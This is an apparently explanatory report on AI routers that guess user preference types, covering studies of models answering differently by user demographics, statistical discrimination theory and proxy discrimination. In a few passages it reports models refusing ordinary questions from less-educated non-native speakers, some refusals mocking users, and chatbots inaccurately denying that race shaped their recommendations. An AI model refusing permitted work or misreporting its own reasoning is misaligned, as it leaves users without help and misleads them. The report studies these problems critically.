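Real tastes are harder to identify. For BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues sorted users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, into four taste types that made up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of the population. An ideal Bayesian calculation identified a user's type 82% of the time after 20 ratings. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and always naming the largest type would be right 42% of the time.

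Seven open language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters then received up to 50 ratings, with the film titles removed. All fell short of the ideal calculation. On average, the two smallest models would have had to move 61% of their probability to different types to match it, and the largest 45%. Some gap was inevitable because the models had only each type's average ratings to work from. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old, so current models may do better.

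Better guesses about type didn't reliably lead to better predictions of the next rating. In a simpler test with coin flips, the larger models often became too confident. This overconfidence would be a problem for a router that weighs costs, because its threshold depends on accurate probabilities.

What people write can reveal more about them than their ratings. In another BayesBench test, each simulated patient either reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's style, while the smallest stayed much closer to chance.

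Shen and colleagues' router did better still, identifying exactly the right preference or pair of preferences in 426 of 499 single requests (85%). But a language model had rewritten those requests to reveal the preferences, with phrases such as "Keep it friendly and short, please!", so the task was closer to reading a stated preference than to guessing a hidden one.

Results also depend on the topic. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) had four small or older models question simulated users, who had hidden preferences such as avoiding spicy food and volunteered nothing. The success rate, meaning the share of conversations that produced an answer meeting every preference, ranged from 32% to 98%. With three preferences to find, it was around 90% for medical care but at most 50% for shopping. Successful conversations often took fewer than six turns. The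 most common mistakes were contradicting a preference the model had already found or applying it only partly.

A long history can also make a router slow to detect a change. In the worked example, after three messages without a cue, the probability of "guided" returns to 50% only after two cues in a row. In a study by Shen and colleagues, simulated students switched preferences partway through an eight-turn lesson. The router chose the newly suitable tutor at the first opportunity in 40% of lessons and never chose it in 34%, though some lessons ended soon after the switch.

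After one ordinary message, a router will probably beat "always choose the largest type" by only a few percentage points, or roughly 65–70% accuracy with two fairly balanced types. It might reach 85% if the wording reveals the user's preference. After 10 to 20 informative messages or ratings, 80–90% is realistic under good conditions, but probably optimistic for types that are rare or hard to tell apart. Few conversations last that long, so most users will reach that stage only if the system keeps its evidence from one conversation to the next.

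## Do assistants already answer differently depending on who seems to be asking?

A single model can treat users differently even if nobody adds a router. It processes the whole conversation before writing each answer, so hints in earlier messages about someone's age or background can affect its advice. Researchers have tested this on ordinary models, mostly by comparing demographic groups, such as men and women, rather than preference types.

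### Early tests with biographies and names

Early tests often told the model outright who was asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model, all long since superseded. On the misconception questions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's weren't statistically significant. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's way of speaking.

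These biographies probably exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Language models also wrote many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that such text tends toward caricature.

Later work suggests that weak English can lower the quality of answers even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for writing help, used a language model to translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, grammar and spelling. An extra point on one of these qualities was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models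 rarely copied spelling mistakes, but poorly organized prompts tended to get less well-organized answers.

This may have more to do with clarity than with any guess about the user. One of the two qualities with the largest effects was content, meaning how relevant and well developed a prompt's ideas are, and anyone would give a worse answer to a vague request. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.55). Still, people who use an assistant because their English is weak seem to get somewhat less help from it.

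In 2024, OpenAI tested a subtler cue, the user's name. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that people often share their names when drafting emails, and ChatGPT can remember them. OpenAI changed only the name in otherwise identical requests and found subtle but systematic differences between groups. OpenAI still listed a fairness evaluation of this kind in its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6. More recent studies suggest that names are one of the weaker cues, so a test that uses only names could miss a lot.

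### Real conversations before the question

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used people's actual writing instead. They took it from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models that includes the participants' demographic details. They placed each conversation before questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each question was worded the same for everyone, and the right answer didn't depend on the person's identity. A doctor checked this for the medical questions.

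They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For yes-or-no questions, they recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes". They called a question sensitive to a trait if this probability differed significantly between groups at the 5% level. In some subject areas, more than half of the questions were sensitive to whether the earlier conversation came from a Black or a White user, or from a woman or a man, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

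Some of the differences were consistent. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor. Other differences depended on the model. On legal questions, groups that got more favorable answers from one model tended to get less favorable ones from the other.

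*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such differences are. The study reused the questions and PRISM, and added 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants were in India and the United States. It tested three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points for legal advice to 2.2 for benefits. The largest gap was 4.9 points, which amounts to a different answer on at most two questions out of 50.

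Individual conversations made a much larger difference. Salary recommendations could be $20,000 higher after one conversation than after another, and yes-or-no advice could differ by 50 points.

### Many small shifts

These results are more consistent than they appear, because Kearney and colleagues counted how many questions showed a difference, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured its size. The largest average salary gap Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400, which is within the later study's range.

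With thousands of conversations, even a small difference becomes statistically significant. Gemma, one of the later study's models, recommended average salaries that differed by about $1,680 between two PRISM users who had discussed different topics. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about $1,500. With 2,000 independent conversations in each group, a gap of about $90 would then be statistically significant at the 5% level.

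The two studies also recorded different things. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70% after men's conversations and 72% after women's, Kearney and colleagues' method could detect the shift. Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the model's answer, using a setting that always picks the likeliest one, so they would get "yes" both times. Under that setting, a small shift can change the answer only when the model is nearly undecided. Kearney and colleagues had chosen medical and legal questions on which their models were most uncertain, so small shifts had more chance to show up.

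The later study's averages could hide some differences, though. If women get "yes" more often than men on ten questions and less often on another ten, those differences can cancel out. The figure of two questions in 50 is a net difference, so the answers could shift on more questions than that.

Both studies also restricted answers to "yes", "no" or a number. A model could give everyone the same verdict but explain it more patiently to some people, or leave out a warning for others, and neither study would detect it. The evidence supports small average differences in verdicts between groups, but we can't infer much from it about tone or detail, which is how the brief and guided models in the mortgage example differ.

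### Topic matters more than identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how well the user's demographic details and many features of the conversation, such as its topic, emotion, politeness and readability, predicted the model's advice. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job hunting.

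They also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

In PRISM, two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still got salary recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to that gap, while a change of group adds only $4 to $25. PRISM's 22 topics are broad, so they miss most of what matters in a conversation. The Community Alignment Dataset describes topics much more precisely, with 560 set opening prompts. In that dataset, all the features together accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations.

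Some groups bring up certain topics more than others. Younger users were more likely to talk about looking for work, which helps explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, which made the models more likely to recommend a doctor. A model can therefore produce a gap between age groups or regions without inferring anyone's age or location. Whether topic is then a proxy for those traits depends on how "proxy" is defined.

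Topic is only part of the explanation, however. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic features typically fell by only about 15%. They also told the language models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with the political questions.

### Different cues, different conclusions

A model may respond differently to a user's stated age than to writing typical of that age. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, using names, explicit statements and conversation histories as cues. It looked for differences by age, gender and race on eight sets of questions, which made 24 comparisons for each cue. Some names were placed in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. These produced a significant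 difference in only one comparison, while real conversation histories did so in nine and users' own statements of the trait in 20.

The direction of the difference could also change when the model was told the user's age. In Kearney and colleagues' study, conversations by older people led to lower recommended salaries and less advice to see a doctor. When Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age, older users got recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher and were over 10 points more likely to be advised to see a doctor. A model told the user's age may assume more experience and more health problems, while a model given only a conversation responds to what older people wrote.

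Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found similar instability across 14.8 million prompts. They compared Black and White users and men and women, using two small open models and GPT-5.2. Which questions got different answers depended much more on the kind of cue than on the group. The correlation was 0.98 between groups with the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between different cues for the same group. An auditor who tested only one cue would find a different direction of bias from the one most cues showed 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

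They then asked the models to guess the user's race. After real conversations by Black users, all three models guessed "Black" less than 2% of the time. When the user explicitly stated that they were Black, two of the models guessed "Black" more than 99% of the time. So most of a conversation's effect on the answers probably doesn't come from the model explicitly inferring that the user is Black and adjusting its answer. One of the open models, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet its answers changed more with that dialect than either of the other models' did. The dialect could affect the advice directly, without any measurable guess about race.

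When a model did guess, the guess seemed to affect its advice. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it classified the user as Black rather than White, controlling for the race that the cue was meant to signal. The signaled race had no significant effect of its own. This is a correlation, so something else in the prompt could have influenced both the guess and the salary.

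To narrow down the cause, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations in which only the identity cues change and the assistant's replies stay fixed. But those cues include food, hobbies and cultural references, so it is hard to change the apparent identity without changing what the person talks about.

### How well models can guess who is asking

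Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess PRISM users' traits from single conversations. This should have been fairly easy, since about 60% of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial topic. Even so, for five of the seven traits, Kimi did no better than if it had always named the largest group.

| Trait | Kimi's guesses | Always naming the largest group |
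| --- | --- | --- |
| English proficiency | 70% | 59% |
| Gender | 59% | 50% |
| Age | 51% | 53% |
| Ethnicity | 68% | 73% |
| Religion | 59% | 60% |
| Marital status | 58% | 59% |
| Education | 33% | 60% |

A model might pick up on a user's trait without being able to name it, so Neplenbroek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two smaller models. The classifiers were usually more accurate than always guessing the largest group, but their accuracy was still low. English proficiency was again the easiest trait to detect, yet it was among the traits that affected the advice least.

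Models can infer more about users from long chat histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT archives from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked a Llama 3.3 model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket. The model's weighted F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 combines the share of each group's members that the model identifies with the share of its guesses that are correct.

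Their results for each group imply that the model guessed about 81% of countries correctly, compared with 43% for always guessing India. For gender, it was right about 76% of the time, against 66% for always guessing "male", and for age about 52%, against 40%. The advantage for gender is about the same as Kimi's from single conversations, although the users, models and categories were different. Age was harder to guess, and the model usually needed much more of the history. It often needed only the first 5% for country and gender, but that could still be dozens of messages, since an average archive held about a thousand.

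The errors followed stereotypes. The model correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women, whom it often misidentified because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, when they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It didn't identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Guesses like these take some privacy from users who fit the stereotype and are likely to give other users treatment meant for someone else.

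### Stereotype or personalization?

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that the same recommendation can be helpful or stereotyping, depending on whether the user wanted the assistant to consider their identity. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" when asking about universities may welcome suggestions of historically Black colleges. Another student who only mentions volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities may want the same list as everyone else.

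Researchers gave seven chatbots, now out of date, about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighborhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things stereotypically associated with a racial group, and some used a dialect. Stating a race had the largest effect. For example, the chatbots recommended neighborhoods with more Black residents to users who said they were Black. Stereotypical references shifted recommendations in the same direction but less strongly, and dialect had little or no effect.

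The chatbots also gave unreliable accounts of what had influenced them. With no racial cue, the neighborhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended were on average 12.5% Black. Among Black users who asked whether race had affected their recommendations, the average was 17.1% when Claude said it hadn't and 36.5% when Claude said it had. Users therefore can't rely on asking an assistant whether it has personalized an answer.

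Ignoring identity altogether also favors white users, because the default answers already suit them. They got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to disclose more about themselves to get recommendations that fit equally well. Kantharuban and colleagues think assistants should use identity only when the user wants them to, and be open about it, but they accept that it is often hard to tell when a user wants this. Even a clear request can produce a narrow answer. When users stated that they were Black, one Llama model recommended neighborhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study.

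### What this means for a router

None of these studies tested routing by preference type, but they suggest that a single model should not be assumed to treat users equally, since its advice already varies with the conversation. To judge a router fairly, a developer would need to compare its group differences with those of the single model it replaces.

The small gaps in single models don't imply that a router's would be small. If two models each treat all groups alike, the gap that routing creates between two groups is

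gap = difference in the share sent to the guided model × difference between the models' results

Suppose the guided model mentions the early repayment charge in 90% of its answers about fixing a mortgage rate, and the brief model does so in 60%. If the router sends 50% of one group and 30% of another to the guided model, the first group learns about the charge 75% of the time and the second 69%. This gap of 6 percentage points is larger than any that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in yes-or-no advice. If the two models differ only in tone, routing doesn't create this gap.

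A router might still guess preference types well, despite the poor guesses about demographics. Someone's request for a definition may reveal little about their gender but a lot about whether they want a guided answer. A router could also treat men and women differently without guessing anyone's gender. If it relies on topic, and men and women tend to bring up different topics, it will send them to the two models at different rates. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 already used the type of conversation as a signal, though not to sort users by preference.

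A router that stores evidence across conversations would draw on data more like Zaman and Garimella's archives than PRISM's short chats. That would give it more information about each user, but if it learned similar stereotypes, a woman who often asks about Linux could have the same problem as the accountant who keeps asking for definitions.

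## In what sense is this statistical discrimination?

A router can send a woman who asks about Linux to the wrong model even if nobody who built it is prejudiced against women. Economists have studied this kind of unequal treatment since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring. Their mathematics applies to routing almost unchanged, but a user who gets the wrong model usually loses less than an applicant who doesn't get the job.

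### Distaste and missing information

The older economic explanation of discrimination is distaste. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, some employers dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes the main objection, that unprejudiced employers would make more money and should eventually take over the market. Later versions of the model answer this objection by assuming that finding a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers have fewer alternatives, so even unprejudiced employers can hire them for less.

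*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) explains discrimination without assuming distaste. Phelps compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or somewhere else. If checking restaurants takes too much effort and the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, it makes sense to always eat elsewhere, even though the hotel would sometimes have been better. Similarly, an employer may use race or sex as a shortcut if one group seems less qualified on average and finding out about each applicant is expensive.

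The employer usually has some individual information, such as a test score, but the score measures ability imperfectly. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put Phelps's idea in a simple form. If ability and test errors both follow a bell curve, the best prediction is

predicted ability = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of test error)

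A perfect test has a w of 1, so the group average doesn't affect the prediction. The noisier the test, the more the group average counts. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 60. If w is 0.6, the employer predicts abilities of 62 and 66. With a better test, for which w is 0.9, the predictions are 68 and 69. A better test would not remove an employer's distaste for a group, but it does make the group average count for less. This is why CCC's workshop report *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) suggests that statistical discrimination may shrink or vanish with better information about individuals.

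Phelps didn't claim that most discrimination was statistical, and thought it harmed its victims just as much if it was.

Each part of the theory has a counterpart in routing.

| Hiring | Routing |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant's true ability | The user's preference type |
| Test score | Cue |
| Group average | Prior for the user's group |
| Predicted ability | Posterior |
| Decision to hire | Choice of model |
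| Distaste for a group | A stricter threshold for that group, with no difference in costs to justify it |

The last row follows *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019), which represents an employer's distaste as a higher hiring threshold for one group. Bayes' rule takes the place of Phelps's formula. It multiplies odds instead of averaging two numbers, but weak individual evidence again leaves the result close to the group's starting point.

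The router in the earlier examples used the same prior for everyone, so it had no group average in Phelps's sense. It would have one if the developer gave different groups different priors, as the quiz-app system did for students in different faculties.

### More accurate overall, worse for atypical users

Suppose a service has two equally large groups of users, A and B. In group A, 20% of users want the guided model, and in group B, 60% do. As before, half of the guided types and 20% of the brief types in each group show the cue by asking for a definition in their first message. Overall, 40% of users want the guided model, so a router that ignores groups gives the guided model to users who show the cue and the brief model to the rest.

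Of 500 users in group A, 100 are guided types and 400 are brief types. The router fails to identify 50 of the guided types and sends 80 of the brief types to the guided model, so it misroutes 130 users, or 26%. Of 500 users in group B, 300 are guided types and 200 are brief types. The router misroutes 150 of the guided types and 40 of the brief types, a total of 190 users, or 38%. Overall, it misroutes 320 of 1,000 users.

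Suppose the router also takes the group into account. Of the 130 users in group A who show the cue, 50 are guided types, so the probability that such a user wants the guided model is 38%. For those who don't show it, the probability is 14%. Both are below 50%, so everyone in group A gets the brief model. In group B, the probabilities are 79% with the cue and 48% without it, so the router treats group B as it did before.

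| Share of users the router misroutes | Ignoring groups | Using groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, guided types | 50% | 100% |
| Group A, brief types | 20% | 0% |
| Group A, everyone | 26% | 20% |
| Group B, guided types | 50% | 50% |
| Group B, brief types | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, everyone | 38% | 38% |
| All users | 32% | 29% |

Using group membership makes the router more accurate overall, because 80 brief types in group A gain the right model and only 50 guided types lose it. But the guided types in group A are the only users made worse off. They used to get the right model half the time and now never get it, even when they ask for a definition. A user in group B who sends the same message gets the guided model.

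Group A's average would hide this, since the group as a whole does better. *When Personalization Harms* (2022), which studies prediction models that use group attributes, notes of its own test of fair use that a gain for a group does not guarantee a gain for each member. It also warns that such models can fail to benefit some of the groups that supply their data. Group B is an example, since its members reveal their group and get nothing in return. The gap in error rates between the groups grows from 12 points to 18.

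The result also holds when one error is worse than the other. With the earlier losses of 3 units for each misrouted guided type and 1 unit for each misrouted brief type, a router that ignores groups gives everyone the guided model, and the total loss is 600 units per 1,000 users. A router that uses groups gives the brief model to users in group A who don't show the cue, because their probability of being guided types is 14%, below the 25% threshold. The total loss falls to 430 units, because brief types in group A lose 320 fewer units and guided types there lose 150 more.

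More evidence helps the atypical users. If a guided type in group A shows the cue in each of the first two messages, the probability that they are a guided type reaches 61%, and the router gives them the guided model. But the damage lasts if the router never revises its first guess. In the earlier simulation with two hidden groups, a system that never revised its guess served the minority worse than a system with no group information.

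### When a cue means less in one group

Groups can also fare differently when they want the same things. Aigner and Cain focused mainly on tests that are noisier for one group, and cited evidence that SAT scores predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. A noisier test has a smaller w, which pulls every prediction toward the group average. High scorers from that group get lower predictions than equally high scorers from the other group, and low scorers get higher ones.

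If pay follows the prediction, these differences cancel out, and two equally able groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore argued that Phelps's model doesn't describe economic discrimination. By their definition, a group suffers discrimination when its average pay doesn't match its average productivity. Phelps instead compared individuals with the same score.

The differences no longer cancel out if the employer hires only above a cutoff. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give an example in which half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants are qualified. A man who passes the test has an 80% chance of being qualified, but a woman who passes has only a 60% chance, because the test is less accurate for women. If a bad hire costs the employer twice as much as a good hire brings in, the employer gains only by hiring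 people with at least a 67% chance of being qualified. The employer therefore hires every man who passes and no women, although the two groups are equally qualified and the employer has nothing against women.

A router that must pick one of two models always has a cutoff, so it meets Aigner and Cain's stricter definition more easily than an employer who adjusts wages. Suppose 40% of native and 40% of non-native English speakers want the guided model, and the rest want the brief one. In both groups, half of those who want the guided model ask for a definition. Among those who want the brief model, 20% of native speakers ask for one, but 40% of non-native speakers do, because experts like the accountant need the English term. A native speaker who asks for a definition therefore has a 62.5% chance of wanting the guided model, compared with 45% for a non-native speaker who asks.

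A router that accounts for this gives every non-native speaker the brief model. That suits the accountant, but non-native speakers who are new to mortgages never get the steps explained. The router misroutes 40% of non-native speakers and 32% of native speakers.

Ignoring the group doesn't solve the problem. If the groups are equally large, a router that pools them puts the probability at 53% for anyone who asks, and so sends them all to the guided model. It then misroutes 44% of non-native speakers, again including the accountant. Patty and Penn similarly warn that group-blind rules may be misguided when the data about one group is noisier. Here the group-blind router misroutes brief types twice as often if they aren't native speakers, whereas it misrouted the same share of each type in A and B in the earlier example, where the cue worked equally well in both groups.

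In recent theory, firms assign workers to tasks, which makes hiring even more like routing. In *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025), firms give each worker the task with the highest expected return, based on a signal of skill and a belief about the worker's group. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) traces the kind of discrimination Aigner and Cain described to how much a group's observable traits reveal about skill, and argues that the link holds well beyond wages. This means a router will tend to give a worse match to people whose writing reveals less about their preferences.

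A router can have a milder version of the problem if it falls back on a general-purpose model when its prediction is uncertain, as the tutoring router described earlier does. It would use that model more often for people with noisy cues, who would get less personalization but also be less likely to get a model designed for someone else. Aigner and Cain also considered a similar case, in which employers dislike risk and therefore pay less to workers whose ability is harder to judge.

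### When the router is wrong about a group

So far, we have assumed that the router's beliefs about each group are correct. Aigner and Cain thought that employers' mistaken beliefs were unlikely to last, because competitors who judged workers more accurately would outperform them. Bohren and colleagues are less confident, because employers may get little feedback on their decisions and stereotypes can exaggerate real differences. They found 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, and only seven tested whether the beliefs behind the discrimination were accurate.

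They also ran a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers and decided how much to offer each worker after seeing a profile that included the worker's country, gender and age. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. A standard analysis would have attributed this gap to distaste for Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and once they learned the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly. Correcting beliefs doesn't always narrow a gap, though. The employers had also underestimated how far women lagged behind men on this task, so correcting that belief would tend to lower offers to women.

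A router could easily have the same problem, for example if its developer estimated the prior from an older product with different users. Suppose the router assumes that 20% of group A want the guided model when 40% actually do. It gives everyone in the group the brief model and misroutes 40% of them, while a router with the correct prior would misroute 32%. As before, the guided types in group A lose, but this time the router is also less accurate overall.

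Bohren and colleagues show that different mixtures of distaste and mistaken belief can produce identical decisions. Here too, a router with the correct prior of 40%, but a threshold of 73% for group A instead of 50%, would choose the same models as the router with the mistaken prior after every possible conversation. An outside auditor who saw only the choices couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate decision to ration the guided model. If the prior and threshold are explicit numbers, the developer can check them directly, but this is harder if the router is a neural network that combines them.

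Competition is probably a weaker check on routers than on employers. A user sees only one answer and may conclude that the assistant is mediocre, without suspecting that a better-suited version exists. Whether a wrong belief could become self-fulfilling, as in Kenneth Arrow's theory of discrimination, depends on how users respond to the answers they get.

### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

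Nearly all job applicants want the job, including those who aren't qualified, so someone hired by mistake still benefits. Users of an assistant want different things, so sending an expert to the guided model is bad for both the expert and the developer. Patty and Penn observe that theories of statistical discrimination tend to focus on the employer's welfare, while work on algorithmic fairness focuses more on the applicants'. In routing, the developer's and users' interests can largely coincide, because a developer generally wants satisfied users.

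The developer's interests and the users' interests differ when one model is cheaper to run. Guided answers are longer, so they cost more to generate. If the developer raises the threshold for the guided model from 50% to 65% to save money, users who show the cue in their first message no longer qualify, since their probability of being a guided type is 62.5%. If routing is based on one message, every guided type would then get the brief model, and the share of users with the wrong model would rise from 32% to 40%. The developer would then be acting much more like an employer who puts profit ahead of the applicant.

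Shared aims don't seem to be enough to prevent statistical discrimination. Doctors and patients presumably both want to save a diseased leg, but in the United States, white patients are less likely to have theirs amputated. *Explaining Racial Disparities in Amputation Rates* discusses a finding that the racial gap is wider in hospitals better equipped to restore blood flow, and suggests that doctors there have a real choice of treatment, which gives them room to discriminate statistically. A developer who adds a second model similarly creates room for unequal treatment.

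The medical evidence doesn't prove that missing information is the cause. *Educating primary care clinicians about health disparities* lists prejudice, stereotypes and greater uncertainty about minority patients as separate mechanisms, and all three could widen a gap when doctors have more options. But uncertainty could widen it even if every doctor wanted the best for every patient.

Hiring also involves scarcity. An employer with one vacancy must turn away everyone else, whereas giving one user a guided answer takes nothing from another. A misrouted user can also ask for more detail, which is easier than appealing against a rejection. These differences lower the stakes, but routing still falls within the theory. In Coate and Loury's well-known 1993 model, discrimination can arise between two groups of workers even though hiring more of one group leaves the other no worse off.

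The comparison is strongest when one version is better by a standard that everyone shares. In the earlier example, the guided model mentions the early repayment charge 90% of the time and the brief model 60%. If the router ignores groups, it sends 26% of group A and 38% of group B to the guided model, so about 68% of group A and 71% of group B learn about the charge. If it uses groups, everyone in group A gets the brief model and 60% learn about the charge, so the gap grows from under 4 points to over 11.

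Group A's match with its stated tastes has improved by 6 points, but its chance of hearing about a fee has dropped by 8. A developer who measured only satisfaction might count this as a success. Almost nobody prefers not to know about a fee, so group A is now like job applicants who have lost something they all wanted.

The same applies if one version refuses more requests. A pharmacist whom the router classifies as a novice may not get an answer about maximum doses, and asking for a different tone won't help. An adult whom ChatGPT's age prediction misclassifies as a minor could be refused answers that other adults get.

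### Sorting by preference and sorting by group

Whether a router discriminates statistically also depends on what counts as a group. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people by the average of their group and not by their own characteristics. Aigner and Cain criticize this definition in a footnote, asking whether a test score is really someone's own characteristic or just membership of the group of people with that score. The same question applies to cues, because asking what "amortization" means is the accountant's own behavior, but the router can interpret it only from what other people who asked wanted.

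Under Thurow's broad definition, any router that guesses engages in statistical discrimination, but so does a librarian who recommends a beginner's book to someone who asks a beginner's question. In this sense, the term describes the limits of evidence more than unfairness. Economists usually apply it to social groups, such as those defined by race, gender or age. Onuchic separates two ways of measuring unequal treatment between such groups, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same router.

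One test for discrimination is whether the router treats people who give the same signal alike. A router that sees only the conversation passes automatically, since it has no separate information about the group. The router that used membership of A or B failed, because it sent people who made the same request for a definition to different models.

The other test is to compare people who want the same thing. The router that ignores A and B passes this test too, since it misroutes half of the guided types and a fifth of the brief types in each group. But the pooled router for native and non-native speakers fails it, even though it treats identical messages the same way. Among experts who want brief answers, it misroutes 40% of the non-native speakers and 20% of the native ones.

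A developer can run the first comparison by changing the group label in the account while keeping the conversation the same. The second is harder because the developer must find out what users want, for example by showing a sample of them both answers and asking which they prefer. Without that check, a router could look fair once the group label is removed, even if the accountant still gets the wrong model.

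## When is a conversational cue a proxy for a protected characteristic?

Removing the group label from a router's inputs may change very little, because other cues can carry the same information. A cue that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, is a *proxy*. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a cue a proxy, and would judge the same router differently.

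### Why deleting the label isn't enough

In the earlier example, 20% of users in group A and 60% in group B want the guided model, and the groups are equally large. Suppose the router no longer has data on group membership, but 90% of group B and 10% of group A share a spelling habit. Within each group, the habit is equally common among guided and brief types. Even so, 56% of all users with the habit want the guided model, compared with 24% of those without it. This gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 40 between the groups themselves.

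Atypical users are again worse off. Guided types in group A now get the guided model only if they have the habit and also ask for a definition. Only 5% do both, whereas half got it when the router ignored groups.

The developer could delete the spelling habit as well, but Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a model will then find less obvious substitutes. An insurer's model without access to genetic test results or family history can still draw on people's television viewing, spending and location. *Learning to Discriminate*, which is about tools that predict reoffending, warns that a model trained without race might even learn a perfect proxy for it, in which case excluding race would not weaken the link between race and the model's mistakes.

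A router that reads whole messages has access to many possible proxies for a protected characteristic. *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features* (Staufer) reports early results showing that tone, spelling errors and local references could all shift a language model's job recommendations.

If the developer deleted every cue that correlates with a protected characteristic, the router would have almost no cues left, so the developer needs to know which correlations matter. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the "hard proxy problem".

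### Cues that predict through the group

Defining a proxy as anything that correlates with a protected characteristic seems too broad. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a test for the gene variant that causes sickle cell anemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that someone who uses it to predict the disease is using a proxy for race.

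Prince and Schwarcz therefore also ask why the cue is useful. They count a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the group. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that looks at whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. The shopping predicts claims because it reveals gender.

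The statistical test is whether the cue still predicts what users want after we control for the protected characteristic. The spelling habit does not, so it is a proxy.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) uses two cases to compare this account with its rivals. In the first, a life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information, but its algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because it reveals a genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. In Prince and Schwarcz's original version, the group campaigned for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Prince and Schwarcz concluded that membership would be a proxy for genes but probably not for race, since it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

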